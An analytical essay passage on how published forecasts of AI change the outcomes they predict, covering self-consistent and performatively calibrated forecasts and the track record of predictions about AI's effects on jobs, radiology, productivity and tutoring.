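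Reactions can also make a forecast come true. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a bank that fails because its customers hear a false rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. Merton added that whoever started the rumour will cite the failure as proof of having been right all along. A correct forecast is therefore weak evidence of insight if the forecast could have caused the outcome. This problem does not arise when predicting the return of Halley's comet, because the prediction has no effect on the comet's orbit.

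### A forecast that survives publication

Two papers in 1954 showed that a forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a poll may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. They asked whether some published forecast would equal the outcome it caused. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarize the argument in *Performative Prediction*.

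Let p be the published chance of an event and R(p) the chance that results from publishing it. The forecast is self-consistent if

R(p) = p.

Let R(p) be the chance of the event once a forecast of p is published, and suppose R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the chance jump. The difference R(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because no chance is below 0, and it can't be positive at p = 1, because no chance is above 1. The difference must therefore equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and a forecaster who publishes that p will be right.

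Suppose that publishing a forecast of p makes the chance of a major cyberattack 0.8 − 0.6p, because companies take more precautions when the forecast is higher. If the forecaster publishes 80%, the chance falls to 32%. If the forecaster publishes 32%, companies relax and the chance is about 61%. Solving p = 0.8 − 0.6p gives p = 0.5, so a published forecast of 50% is exactly right.

A forecaster who doesn't know the formula could find this number by trial and error if the situation kept recurring. If they published the previous round's true chance each time, the forecasts would be 80%, 32%, 61%, 44%, 54% and so on, each 0.6 times as far from 50% as the one before. For machine-learning models that developers retrain repeatedly, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general theorem that the corrections converge if people's reactions are weak enough. In the example above, if each extra percentage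 point in the forecast cut the chance by more than a point, every correction would overshoot further than the last.

The self-consistent forecast is honest, but its expected Brier score is 0.25, the same as forecasting a coin flip, and no other published number does better. If saying nothing has the same effect as publishing 0%, a forecaster could privately forecast 80% and expect a better score of 0.16. Publication makes the attack both less likely and less predictable, so the ceiling on accuracy depends partly on who hears the forecast.

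When people's reactions reinforce a forecast, more than one forecast may be correct once published. Suppose Merton's bank has a 90% chance of failing if a respected forecaster puts the chance above 50%, and a 10% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would each be correct if published, with the same expected Brier score of 0.09. The forecaster has no reason based on accuracy to choose one over the other, though the bank's customers would prefer the 10% forecast.

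Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a self-consistent forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. To find it, the forecaster has to know R, which depends on how many people will believe the forecast. Nobody has measured R for AI forecasts, and Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers still dispute how strongly people react even to election polls, which they have studied for decades.

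Palacio-Vera's own model gives more reason for hope in some situations. One is when many people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a road they think will be busy, and revise their expectations after each error. A forecaster who could have predicted the outcome correctly in private can then also do so in public, even without knowing how many people believe the forecast. When nearly everyone copies what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, the main obstacle is that people may not believe the forecaster. Investors who buy AI shares because they expect others to buy are more like the bank's customers than the drivers.

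### When reactions jump

The 1954 argument can fail if R isn't continuous. Suppose a government will ban a dangerous use of AI if the published chance of a disaster is at least 50%. The ban always works, and without it the disaster is certain. No published forecast can then be right, because the disaster happens if the forecast is below 50% and doesn't happen if it is 50% or higher.

Some people react to a forecast only when it crosses a threshold. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed cut-off. When many people react, their different thresholds may blend into a nearly smooth overall response. Forecasts of AI can depend on the reactions of a few governments and companies, so sudden jumps in the response are a more serious concern.

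The problem can become solvable again if the forecaster is uncertain about the threshold. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the government's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 30% to 70%. If the forecaster publishes a probability p in that range, their own probability of disaster is (0.7 − p)/0.4, which equals p when p is 50%. A 50% forecast therefore best summarizes what the forecaster knows, even though someone who knew the threshold could say for certain whether the disaster would follow.

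### Perdomo's theorem

Perdomo proved that forecasters can pass demanding tests of calibration even if reactions jump. The tests require what he calls performative multicalibration, which means that for every test c on a chosen list,

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε.

Here x is what the forecaster knows about a case, p is the published forecast, y is the outcome, E is the average over cases, and ε is a small tolerance. Each test assigns the case a weight c between −1 and 1. If c is always 1, the average forecast only has to match the average outcome, so in the example of the ban, a forecaster who alternated between 0% and 100% would pass despite being wrong every time. That forecaster fails the test c = p, because the average in the formula is then −0.5. Other tests can check particular groups of cases, such as those in one country.

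The forecaster can meet the requirement as follows:

1. Make a long series of public forecasts and observe the outcome after each one.
2. Before the next forecast, consider every possible p. For each, add up the past errors y − p, giving more weight to cases like the new one and to forecasts close to the p under consideration.
3. If the sum is positive at every p, past forecasts were too low, so publish 100%. If it is negative at every p, publish 0%. Otherwise find a p where the sum is zero and publish that.
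4. Repeat. Because the past errors balance at the chosen p, the new error can't keep pushing the total in one direction, whatever people do in response. After T forecasts the total error on each test is at most roughly proportional to √T, so the average error shrinks towards zero.
5. For a new case, pick one of the rules used in earlier rounds at random and publish the forecast it gives.

The third step uses the same crossing argument as the 1954 papers, but only the weights have to be continuous. The forecaster chooses the weights, and people's reactions can jump by any amount.

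In the example of the ban, the forecaster can publish 49% or 51% with equal probability. The disaster always follows a forecast of 49% and never follows one of 51%, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50%. For any test c, the average in the formula is

0.255 × [c(0.49) − c(0.51)].

With c = p this is only −0.005, and it moves closer to zero as the two forecasts get closer together. A test that treated 49% and 51% as entirely different would expose the forecaster immediately. Perdomo's informal summary refers to all bounded tests, but the formal result about such mixtures covers only tests continuous in p.

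These forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their expected Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always predicting the average, so R² is −0.04. R² approaches 0 as the two forecasts get closer. Yet someone who hears the forecast and knows the government's rule can predict perfectly whether the disaster will happen, provided they don't announce their prediction in time to change the government's decision.

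Perdomo's example shows that calibration can even lead to the worst possible accuracy. The true chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who switches between 50% and a slightly higher number passes the continuous tests but scores about 0.25, the worst score possible in this example. Publishing 0% makes the chance 1% and scores 0.01. Publishing 100% makes the chance 99% and also scores 0.01. When a forecaster becomes more accurate by changing the outcome, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it steering, as opposed to learning. The 0% and 100% forecasts are equally accurate, but if the event is a disaster, publishing 100% makes it almost certain to happen.

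### What if the event happens only once?

The theorem needs many repeated cases. With k tests and n past forecasts, Perdomo's method guarantees with 95% confidence that the average error on every test is at most

√(k/n) + 4√((ln k + ln 20)/n).

For ten tests, this bound is about 0.12 after 10,000 forecasts. After 100 forecasts it is above 1, which guarantees nothing, because the error can't exceed 1. The method may do better than its guarantee, but a forecaster with a handful of cases can't count on that.

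People must also keep reacting to the same forecast in the same way, but they may pay less attention after a few false alarms. The theorem assumes that each outcome depends only on that case and its own forecast, whereas a ban introduced after one AI forecast would affect every later case. The forecasts also must not change the facts used to make them. Companies that learn which benchmark scores regulators use to predict risk might stop publishing those scores.

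Some forecasts about AI come fairly close to meeting these conditions. For example, an electricity company might predict whether each of thousands of planned data centres will be built. But the first AI system able to replace human AI researchers will arrive only once. Choosing at random between 49% and 51% doesn't help with a single disaster, since the forecaster publishes only one of them and is off by about 50 percentage points either way. The 1954 argument can still apply to a single event if people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast and the forecaster knows what they will be, but one outcome can't show whether the forecaster estimated those reactions correctly.

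### Have forecasts of AI changed anything?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie distinguished between people using a model, the model changing what they do, and its use making the world more like the model. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites his standard example of the third and strongest effect, a formula for pricing stock options that "made itself true" as traders came to rely on it. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), Biggs tests whether a belief fulfilled itself by asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. Experiments answer this best, such as the one in which the Music Lab researchers showed people false download counts. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on a major AI forecast.

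Evidence that people have read such forecasts is easy to find. In February 2026 the AI executive Matt Shumer published an essay warning white-collar workers to be afraid, and it received 85 million views, according to Fortune (2026). The view count doesn't show whether anyone changed jobs or any company changed its plans.

There is more evidence of an effect from an essay that Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published the same month. Written as though looking back from 2028, it described how AI had replaced vast numbers of office workers and pushed American unemployment into double digits. The next day the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points. DePorre (2026) called the essay the main reason for the selling, although its authors had clearly stated that it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously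 suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to the panic over a 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion.

The timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Investors were already nervous about AI, and FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) questioned whether the fall was really about AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, show that the usual methods for estimating how news affects share prices are especially biased in volatile periods and when the timing of the news is related to market conditions. Even if the essay did cause share prices to fall in February 2026, that wouldn't show that it affected unemployment in 2028. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported that the trading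 firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days.

In politics, the best evidence that a forecast had an effect is often that an official cited it. In May 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed steps towards global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the experts' warnings. The statement clearly influenced how Guterres justified the proposals. We don't know whether the UN would have made similar proposals without it, or whether the proposals have changed the risk.

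Electricity provides the strongest case because the market's rules make prices depend on a forecast. Utility Dive explains that PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, normally buys generating capacity three years ahead, based on its own demand forecast. If PJM forecasts more data centres, it buys more capacity and the price rises. Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction* reports that the market's independent monitor estimated that forecast additional data-centre demand added $21.3 billion to the cost of three auctions, or 45% of the total. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* quotes a monitor's report that speculative forecasts raised capacity prices by 61%, while existing and committed data centres raised them by 4%. The figures depend on estimates of what an auction would have cost without the forecast demand, but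 there is little doubt that the forecasts raised prices.

It is less clear whether the forecasts' effects made them more or less accurate. High prices could discourage companies from building data centres. But the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents electricity customers, warned that including the planned data centres in the forecast would lead to new transmission projects, which could make it easier to connect data centres later. A forecast of scarce electricity could also prevent the shortage by attracting new power stations, but PJM guarantees the price for only a single year, and it has said that this design can't secure enough supply, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). A price cap further weakens the incentive to build. Without it, the most recent auction covered by Utility Dive would have cost 38% more.

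Forecasts of powerful AI could also speed up its arrival. Fisher and Severini argue that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to build it first. Vernor Vinge made a similar prediction in 1993. Their argument is plausible, but companies also invest because customers pay for today's AI systems. Researchers would have to identify investment that companies would not have made without the forecasts to measure the forecasts' effect.

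### Secrets and rivals

Competition makes these reactions harder to predict. A company choosing when to release a model may, like Holmes, benefit from being unpredictable to its rivals. Secrecy makes its choices about as hard for outsiders to predict as random ones. For example, Anthropic kept some evidence out of METR's public assessment, and compute figures were missing from Costa's audit.

To find a self-consistent forecast, an outsider has to know how a company would respond to it, and secrecy hides that as well as the company's current progress. Suppose a respected group publishes a forecast that gives one company a 70% chance of reaching some milestone within a year. A rival might spend more to get there first or, if it privately knows that the milestone is harder than it looks, do nothing. The forecaster can't tell which without knowing the rival's plans. Disclosing those plans would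 help the forecaster, but it would also show competitors what to copy, which could change the outcome.

### Forecasting each policy separately

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by making a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of an event if some condition holds. In the ban example, the forecaster could publish a 100% chance of disaster without a ban and a 0% chance with one. Both numbers stay correct whatever the government decides after reading them. They are also more useful than any single probability, because they show what the ban would achieve.

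But only one of the two forecasts can be scored. If the government introduces the ban, nobody will observe what would have happened without it. The AI Futures Project's forecast of when AI will be able to replace the best researchers, for example, assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If governments did slow it because of the forecast, nobody could tell whether the forecast had been accurate.

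Conditional forecasts can also mislead when the policy is a response to danger. Suppose a government introduces a safety rule only when it sees that a situation is dangerous. The forecaster and the public can't tell whether the situation is dangerous, and dangerous and safe situations are equally common.

| Situation | Chance of an accident without the rule | Chance with the rule | What the government does |
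|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60% | 30% | introduces the rule |
| Calm | 10% | 5% | does nothing |

The rule halves the risk in both situations. Yet accidents follow in 30% of the cases with the rule and 10% of the cases without it, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster would publish those two numbers, and a reader could easily conclude that the rule triples the risk. It would be more useful to know the chance of an accident if someone imposed or withheld the rule regardless of the situation, which is 17.5% with the rule and 35% without it. Forecasters can learn these numbers from experiments or from policies introduced for unrelated reasons, but both are rare for major decisions about AI.

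A forecast also cannot name every condition that matters. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether each of ten governments adopts a rule, give 1,024 combinations. A forecast about one policy must still average over the reactions of companies, investors and other governments, some of whom will read the forecast. If it gives a 90% chance that companies will move their research abroad under a new rule, rival governments may start offering them subsidies, which makes the move more likely. People may act even on something clearly described as only a scenario. If DePorre is right, investors sold shares in response to the Citrini essay despite such a statement.

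## How accurate have forecasts of AI's social effects been?

To forecast AI's effect on jobs, incomes or schools, someone who knew exactly what next year's systems could do would still have to predict who will use them, how work will change, and how customers and lawmakers will respond. Few dated forecasts of such effects exist, and most have not yet reached their deadlines.

### From ability to effect

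Suppose a forecaster wants to know what share of working hours AI will save in insurance offices by 2030. A rough answer multiplies five estimates:

- the share of the work that AI systems can do (40%)
- the share of that work done in firms that adopt them (50%)
- the share of time saved on each task, once staff have reorganised their work and checked the results (40%)
- the share of these uses that laws, regulators and insurers allow (50%)
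- the share of the saving that remains after cheaper service attracts more customers (50%)

The product is 2%. Now suppose each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning that the true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. When numbers multiply, their logarithms add, and if the errors are independent the variances of those logarithms add too. Five links therefore have √5 times the spread of one, and the product is uncertain by a factor of

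2^√5 ≈ 4.7.

The saving could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 9% of hours. This is only approximate, since no share can exceed 100%.

If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the factor becomes 2^√(5 + 20ρ). It rises to about 15 when ρ is 0.5 and to 32 when ρ is 1, meaning all the errors move together. Errors could move together if systems turn out better than expected, so that more firms adopt them and each firm saves more time. Errors can also offset each other, for example if rapid job losses lead to stricter laws. If ρ is −0.1, the factor falls to 3.3.

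A perfect forecast of AI's abilities would remove the uncertainty from only one link in the chain. If the errors in the links are independent, the overall error would fall from a factor of 4.7 to a factor of 4. The forecast would help more if the errors were correlated, because forecasters who knew AI's abilities would also know more about its adoption.

The direction of the effect is an assumption in this arithmetic. If cheaper service attracts enough new customers, the offices may need more staff than before.

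### Social scientists against simple rules

The later links depend on how whole societies change. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) tested how well researchers can predict such changes in the United States. In its first tournament, 86 teams made monthly forecasts for the year from May 2020. They could choose among 12 measures, covering life satisfaction, mood on social media, support for the two main parties, political polarisation, and bias about race and gender. Every team received the monthly figures since January 2017. In a second tournament in November 2020, 120 teams forecast the next six months.

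The organisers compared the forecasts with three simple rules: use the historical average, extend the past trend in a straight line, or start from the latest figure and add random changes like those in the past. In the first tournament, the scientists clearly beat all three rules on only one of the 12 measures, a survey of stereotypes about gender and careers. In the second, they did so on five. In the first tournament, they were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public, although they did better on four measures.

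In the first tournament, errors were smaller on average for later months than for earlier ones. The organisers divided each forecast's error by the typical pre-pandemic error of a rule that predicts no change. This ratio averaged 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the last six. Many of the measures had shifted sharply early in the pandemic and then started to return to their old levels, so a forecast based on older data was less accurate for the summer of 2020 than for the following spring.

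The scientists were probably not at a ceiling, since some methods worked better than others. Teams that used past data beat those that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simpler statistical models beat complicated ones. Having published research on the topic helped a little, while confidence in the forecast made no difference. Yet a straight-line forecast had a smaller error about half the time, even against the five best teams for each measure. Either there was little to predict beyond the trend, or nobody had found out how to predict the rest.

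The Forecasting Collaborative suggests several reasons for the poor results. Effects found in laboratories may be weaker in ordinary life, theories about individuals may not apply to whole societies, and societal change may be partly random. It also warns that a pandemic is an unusual test. If AI changes society abruptly, forecasters will have the same difficulty, because their data will come from calmer years.

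### What Frey and Osborne predicted

The best-known figure about AI and work comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which put 47% of American employment at high risk of computerisation. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", but the think tank ITIF (2022) treated the figure as a failed prediction that 47% of jobs would disappear.

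Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. An algorithm was then trained on these labels and nine features of the jobs, such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion they require, and used to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated. The 47% figure is the share of 2010 employment in occupations with a probability of at least 70%. Frey and Osborne thought these jobs could be automated within "perhaps a decade or two".

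Frey and Osborne estimated only whether jobs could technically be automated. They said they had left out wages, the cost of machines, regulation, public resistance, and the possibility that automating some tasks would free workers for others. When they tested their algorithm, it reproduced their own labels well. This showed that their judgements were consistent, but not whether those judgements were right about the future.

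Other researchers reached very different figures for the same link. Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work* mentions estimates from two studies that 9% and 14% of jobs were at risk. The highest of the three estimates is about five times the lowest, more than the factor of 4.7 for the entire chain in the insurance example.

Frey and Osborne did not forecast total employment, so the 16 million jobs the American economy added between 2013 and ITIF's analysis don't show that they were wrong. A fairer test is whether the occupations they considered riskiest shrank the most. ITIF found a correlation of only 0.26 between risk and job loss from 2013 to 2021, so the risk scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in job loss. Employment of insurance underwriters, the occupation ITIF identified as the riskiest, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, rated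 the safest, fell by 8.9%.

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, checked 70 of the occupations against employment from 2019 to 2024.

| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Occupations | Average change in employment | Share of occupations that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | 58% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | 61% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | 50% |

The low-risk group did best, as expected. The moderate group did worse than the high-risk group because the averages count every occupation equally, and the high-risk group includes fashion models, whose employment rose by 131%. Without them, the high-risk group's average would also be about −6%. The comparison has other weaknesses. The pandemic fell in the middle of the period, and the 70 occupations are not a random sample, because Broady and colleagues took them from lists of the jobs most and least suited to Microsoft's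 AI assistant, Copilot.

Some individual predictions did well. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99% chance of computerisation, and employment of telemarketers fell by 51%. They expected creative work to be among the last to be automated and gave writers a 3.8% chance. Writers are now among the workers whose tasks Copilot can help with most, yet their employment rose by 4%. Frey and Osborne were wrong about what AI would be able to do, although the jobs they had considered safe did survive.

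Frey and Osborne revisited their paper after ChatGPT's release and asked whether they had underestimated automation's near-term effects, according to Fortune (2023). The later of the paper's two rough deadlines is 2033. Epoch AI reports that changes in hiring and wages partly support several methods of predicting automation by software and robots. It also reports that most methods only rank jobs by how automatable they are, without predicting when they will be automated.

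### Ten years of radiology

The New Republic reports that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. He also said that people should stop training radiologists.

The ten years have now passed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an economist's figure that the number of active American radiologists grew by about 10% over the decade. Their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025, and employers were advertising 7,469 jobs in May 2026. Hospitals also kept training radiologists, and the specialty filled 97.6% of its training places in 2026, according to RT Medical (2026).

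Hinton's forecast of AI's abilities was much better than the advice he based on it. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Later products beat radiologists on benchmark tests for hundreds of diseases. The other steps between AI's abilities and its effect on jobs explain why this didn't reduce employment.

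A radiology model's accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a different hospital, partly because hospitals have different equipment and record data differently. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. One reader of Works in Progress objected that this figure is too low for a typical radiologist, because the study counted meals as part of the working day and included specialists who operate on patients.

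Demand also grew, with radiologists' case loads rising by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Suppose the total number of scans rises by that much, and reading them initially takes 36% of working time. If all other work grows at the same rate, AI must cut reading time per scan by 56% to keep the total workload from rising. If the other work doesn't grow, a 20% cut is enough. A forecaster would have to know how the rest of the job responds to more scans, as well as how much the software speeds up reading.

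Forecasters could have looked up several of these facts in 2016. The time study was four years old, and hospitals had already automated some of the work by replacing film with digital images in the early 2000s. Radiologists worked faster after that change, yet imaging per insured patient rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008. Forecasters also had the example of earlier software for finding breast cancer, which did well in trials and was used for about 74% of American mammograms by 2010. But a study of 43 clinics had found that those that adopted it did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

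In 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may turn out to be right, but a forecast that gives a direction without a date can't be scored.

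The forecast may also have affected the supply of radiologists, through the kind of reaction described in the previous chapter. The New Republic's author, who works in the field, knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Applications for radiology training were 14% lower in 2026 than at their 2023 peak, and RT Medical suggests worries about AI may be one reason.

### Why estimates of growth differ tenfold

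Economists have turned the chain into a formula. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses it to estimate how much AI will raise total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, apply the same formula with different inputs:

gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those where AI is worth its cost × labour cost saved × labour's share of total cost.

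| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of total cost | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

Acemoglu's estimate works out to 0.07 percentage points per year, and Aghion and Bunel's to 0.68. Their inputs don't look incompatible when compared one by one, but the differences multiply. On a logarithmic scale, the share of tasks exposed to AI accounts for about half the gap, and the share worth automating accounts for about a third.

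The lower exposure figure comes from a study of which tasks language models could speed up considerably, and the higher one from a study of the abilities that jobs require. The studies define exposure differently, so better data alone would not reconcile the figures. The disagreement about cost is easier to judge. The 23% figure comes from research on image recognition at the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI will not get cheaper, whereas the 50% figure is based on computing costs falling by 22% a year.

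Anthropic's January 2026 estimate differs from Acemoglu's for other reasons. According to *AI Economics* (2026), its exposure figure is almost the same as his, at 18–20% of wages. But Acemoglu used experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which AI made people up to 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic used conversations with its model Claude from late 2025 and found that Claude made people 9 to 12 times as fast. Anthropic also left out the test of whether AI is worth its cost, reasoning that people who already use Claude must find it worthwhile. It estimated 1.8 percentage points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjusting for failed tasks and new bottlenecks.

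A task done ten times as fast takes 90% less time. Using 90% instead of 27% in Acemoglu's formula, and dropping the cost test, raises the estimate from 0.07 to about 1 percentage point a year. Part of that increase comes from newer data, since AI systems improved a great deal between the two sets of measurements. But people tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to speed up, so the average saving across all exposed tasks is probably smaller than 90%.

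If the formula behind these estimates is wrong, they are all wrong. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Acemoglu's method leaves out entirely new products and the gains when weak firms close. Aghion and Bunel add that AI could permanently raise growth by speeding up research, though a lack of competition among AI suppliers could hold growth back.

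Aghion and Bunel also make a second estimate without the formula. AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it has as much effect as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, or 0.8 points if it has as much as computers did in the United States around 2000. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity because factories first had to be rearranged around small motors. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so they expect gains from AI within a few years. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s.

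The periods covered by these growth estimates have not ended, and the results may not settle the dispute when they do. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI. Its ten-year average then has a standard deviation of 0.47 points, while Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's differ by only 0.61 points. It would take about 24 years of data for that gap to equal two standard deviations of the average, even if economists knew what growth would have been without AI.

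Recent forecasts about jobs are no easier to score. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That sets a deadline of 2030, but "could" doesn't give a probability. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has since put more weight on AI changing and expanding some kinds of work. The economist Christoph Herpfer said in 2026 that most jobs are probably reasonably safe in the medium run unless AI becomes generally as capable as people. His forecast has no date, and it doesn't cover what happens if AI does become that capable, which is the case that worries people most.

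### Three trials of AI tutors

Randomised trials give faster answers. Three that reported in 2026 tested AI tutors, and their results point in different directions.

In Sierra Leone, pupils used a tutor based on Google's Gemini for eight weeks in teacher-led lessons. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that their maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress, and that stronger students gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning website Khan Academy with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the AI tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares sections of the same course across 30 instructors at an American university,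 and finds that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

The Tennessee result is the easiest to explain, because students can't learn much from a tutor they don't open. The other two are harder to explain. Perhaps teachers in Sierra Leone kept pupils working through the problems, while university students had the tutor solve them. But the trials also differed in the students' ages, the software and the measure of success, and three results aren't enough to tell which difference mattered.

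Three results are too few to give a useful prediction for a fourth setting. If we count the Tennessee tutor's added effect as zero and treat the results as if they were on the same scale and came from a normal distribution, their average is −0.04 and their standard deviation is 0.32. The 95% range for the next result then runs from about −1.6 to 1.5.

If trials in 30 settings showed the same average and spread, the range would narrow to between −0.7 and 0.6, and even thousands of trials would hardly narrow it further. That many trials would give a precise estimate of the average effect, but they would not show whether a particular school should expect a gain or a loss. To predict that, researchers need to find the features that distinguish the settings where tutors help. A small pilot in the school itself might be the quickest way to learn whether tutors help there, though its result could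 change once the novelty wears off or the software is updated.

### A ceiling, or too few answers?

Someone who forecasts the next day's rain learns the result 365 times a year. An economist who makes consecutive ten-year forecasts learns four results in a forty-year career, and by then the AI systems in the first forecast will be long obsolete. People who forecast AI's social effects have had almost no practice, so their poor record is about what we'd expect whether or not there is a low ceiling on accuracy.

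But faster feedback doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Halfway through the first tournament, the Forecasting Collaborative showed the teams how their predictions had turned out. Teams that revised their forecasts became more accurate, but no more accurate than newcomers who had the same data. The improvement apparently came from the extra data, not from seeing their own mistakes. Six months and one round of feedback may have been too little for the teams to learn from those mistakes.

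The clearest avoidable error was in radiology, because forecasters could have found out in 2016 how radiologists spent their time and what had happened when earlier technology sped up their work. Other errors would have been harder to avoid. In 2013 nobody had the information to predict that software would learn to write essays before robots could clean hotel rooms. Frey and Osborne could have given writers a higher probability of automation to allow for surprises, but they had no good way to know how much higher.

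The record doesn't establish a ceiling, but it suggests that forecasts become less reliable with each link they include. Researchers could get answers sooner by forecasting the links separately. Within weeks, they can measure how often students open an AI tutor, and within months, how much time software saves a radiologist. If they forecast five links in each of 20 occupations every year, they would have 100 results a year instead of one per decade. Those results would not be independent, since a single new AI model could affect all of them, but they would show which links forecasters keep getting wrong.

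## Can better forecasters, including AI systems, raise the ceiling?

Hinton's radiology forecast left out facts that were easy to look up, so a more careful forecaster could have done better. Finding new information raises the ceiling, while making better use of the same information only brings a forecaster closer to it. Researchers have estimated how much of each happens when they train forecasters, put them in teams or select the best ones. AI systems have since caught up with the best people on many short-term questions, which could mean that both are close to a limit.

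### Bias, noise and missing information

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored a tournament in which thousands of people forecast world events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the results to divide forecasters' errors into three parts. It illustrates them with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the chance of two heads.

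| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | always 25% | 0.188 |
| Biased: thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | always 36% | 0.200 |
| Informed: sees the first toss | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.125 |
| Noisy: sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.250 |

The informed and noisy forecasters give the same mix of answers, so nobody could tell them apart without seeing the outcomes.

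For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up every signal that bears on the outcome, including signals that arrive after the forecast. Call the total Z\*, scaled so that its variance is 1, and suppose the event happens if Z\* is above zero. If Z is the forecaster's own reading of that total, then

bias = E[Z] − E[Z\*],

information = Cov(Z, Z\*),

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*).

Information is scored from 0 to 1, and a forecaster who scored 1 would know everything, including the future. Signals that don't exist yet therefore count as missing information, and even the most skilled forecaster can't obtain them.

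### What training, teams and selection changed

The tournament's organisers randomly assigned some people to a short course in probability and some to teams that could debate their forecasts. Each year they also picked the top 2% of forecasters as superforecasters and put them in teams together. The table shows the model's estimates of how much each remedy lowered the expected Brier score a month before the outcome.

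| Remedy | Compared with | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | untrained individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Teams | trained individuals | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Selection | ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

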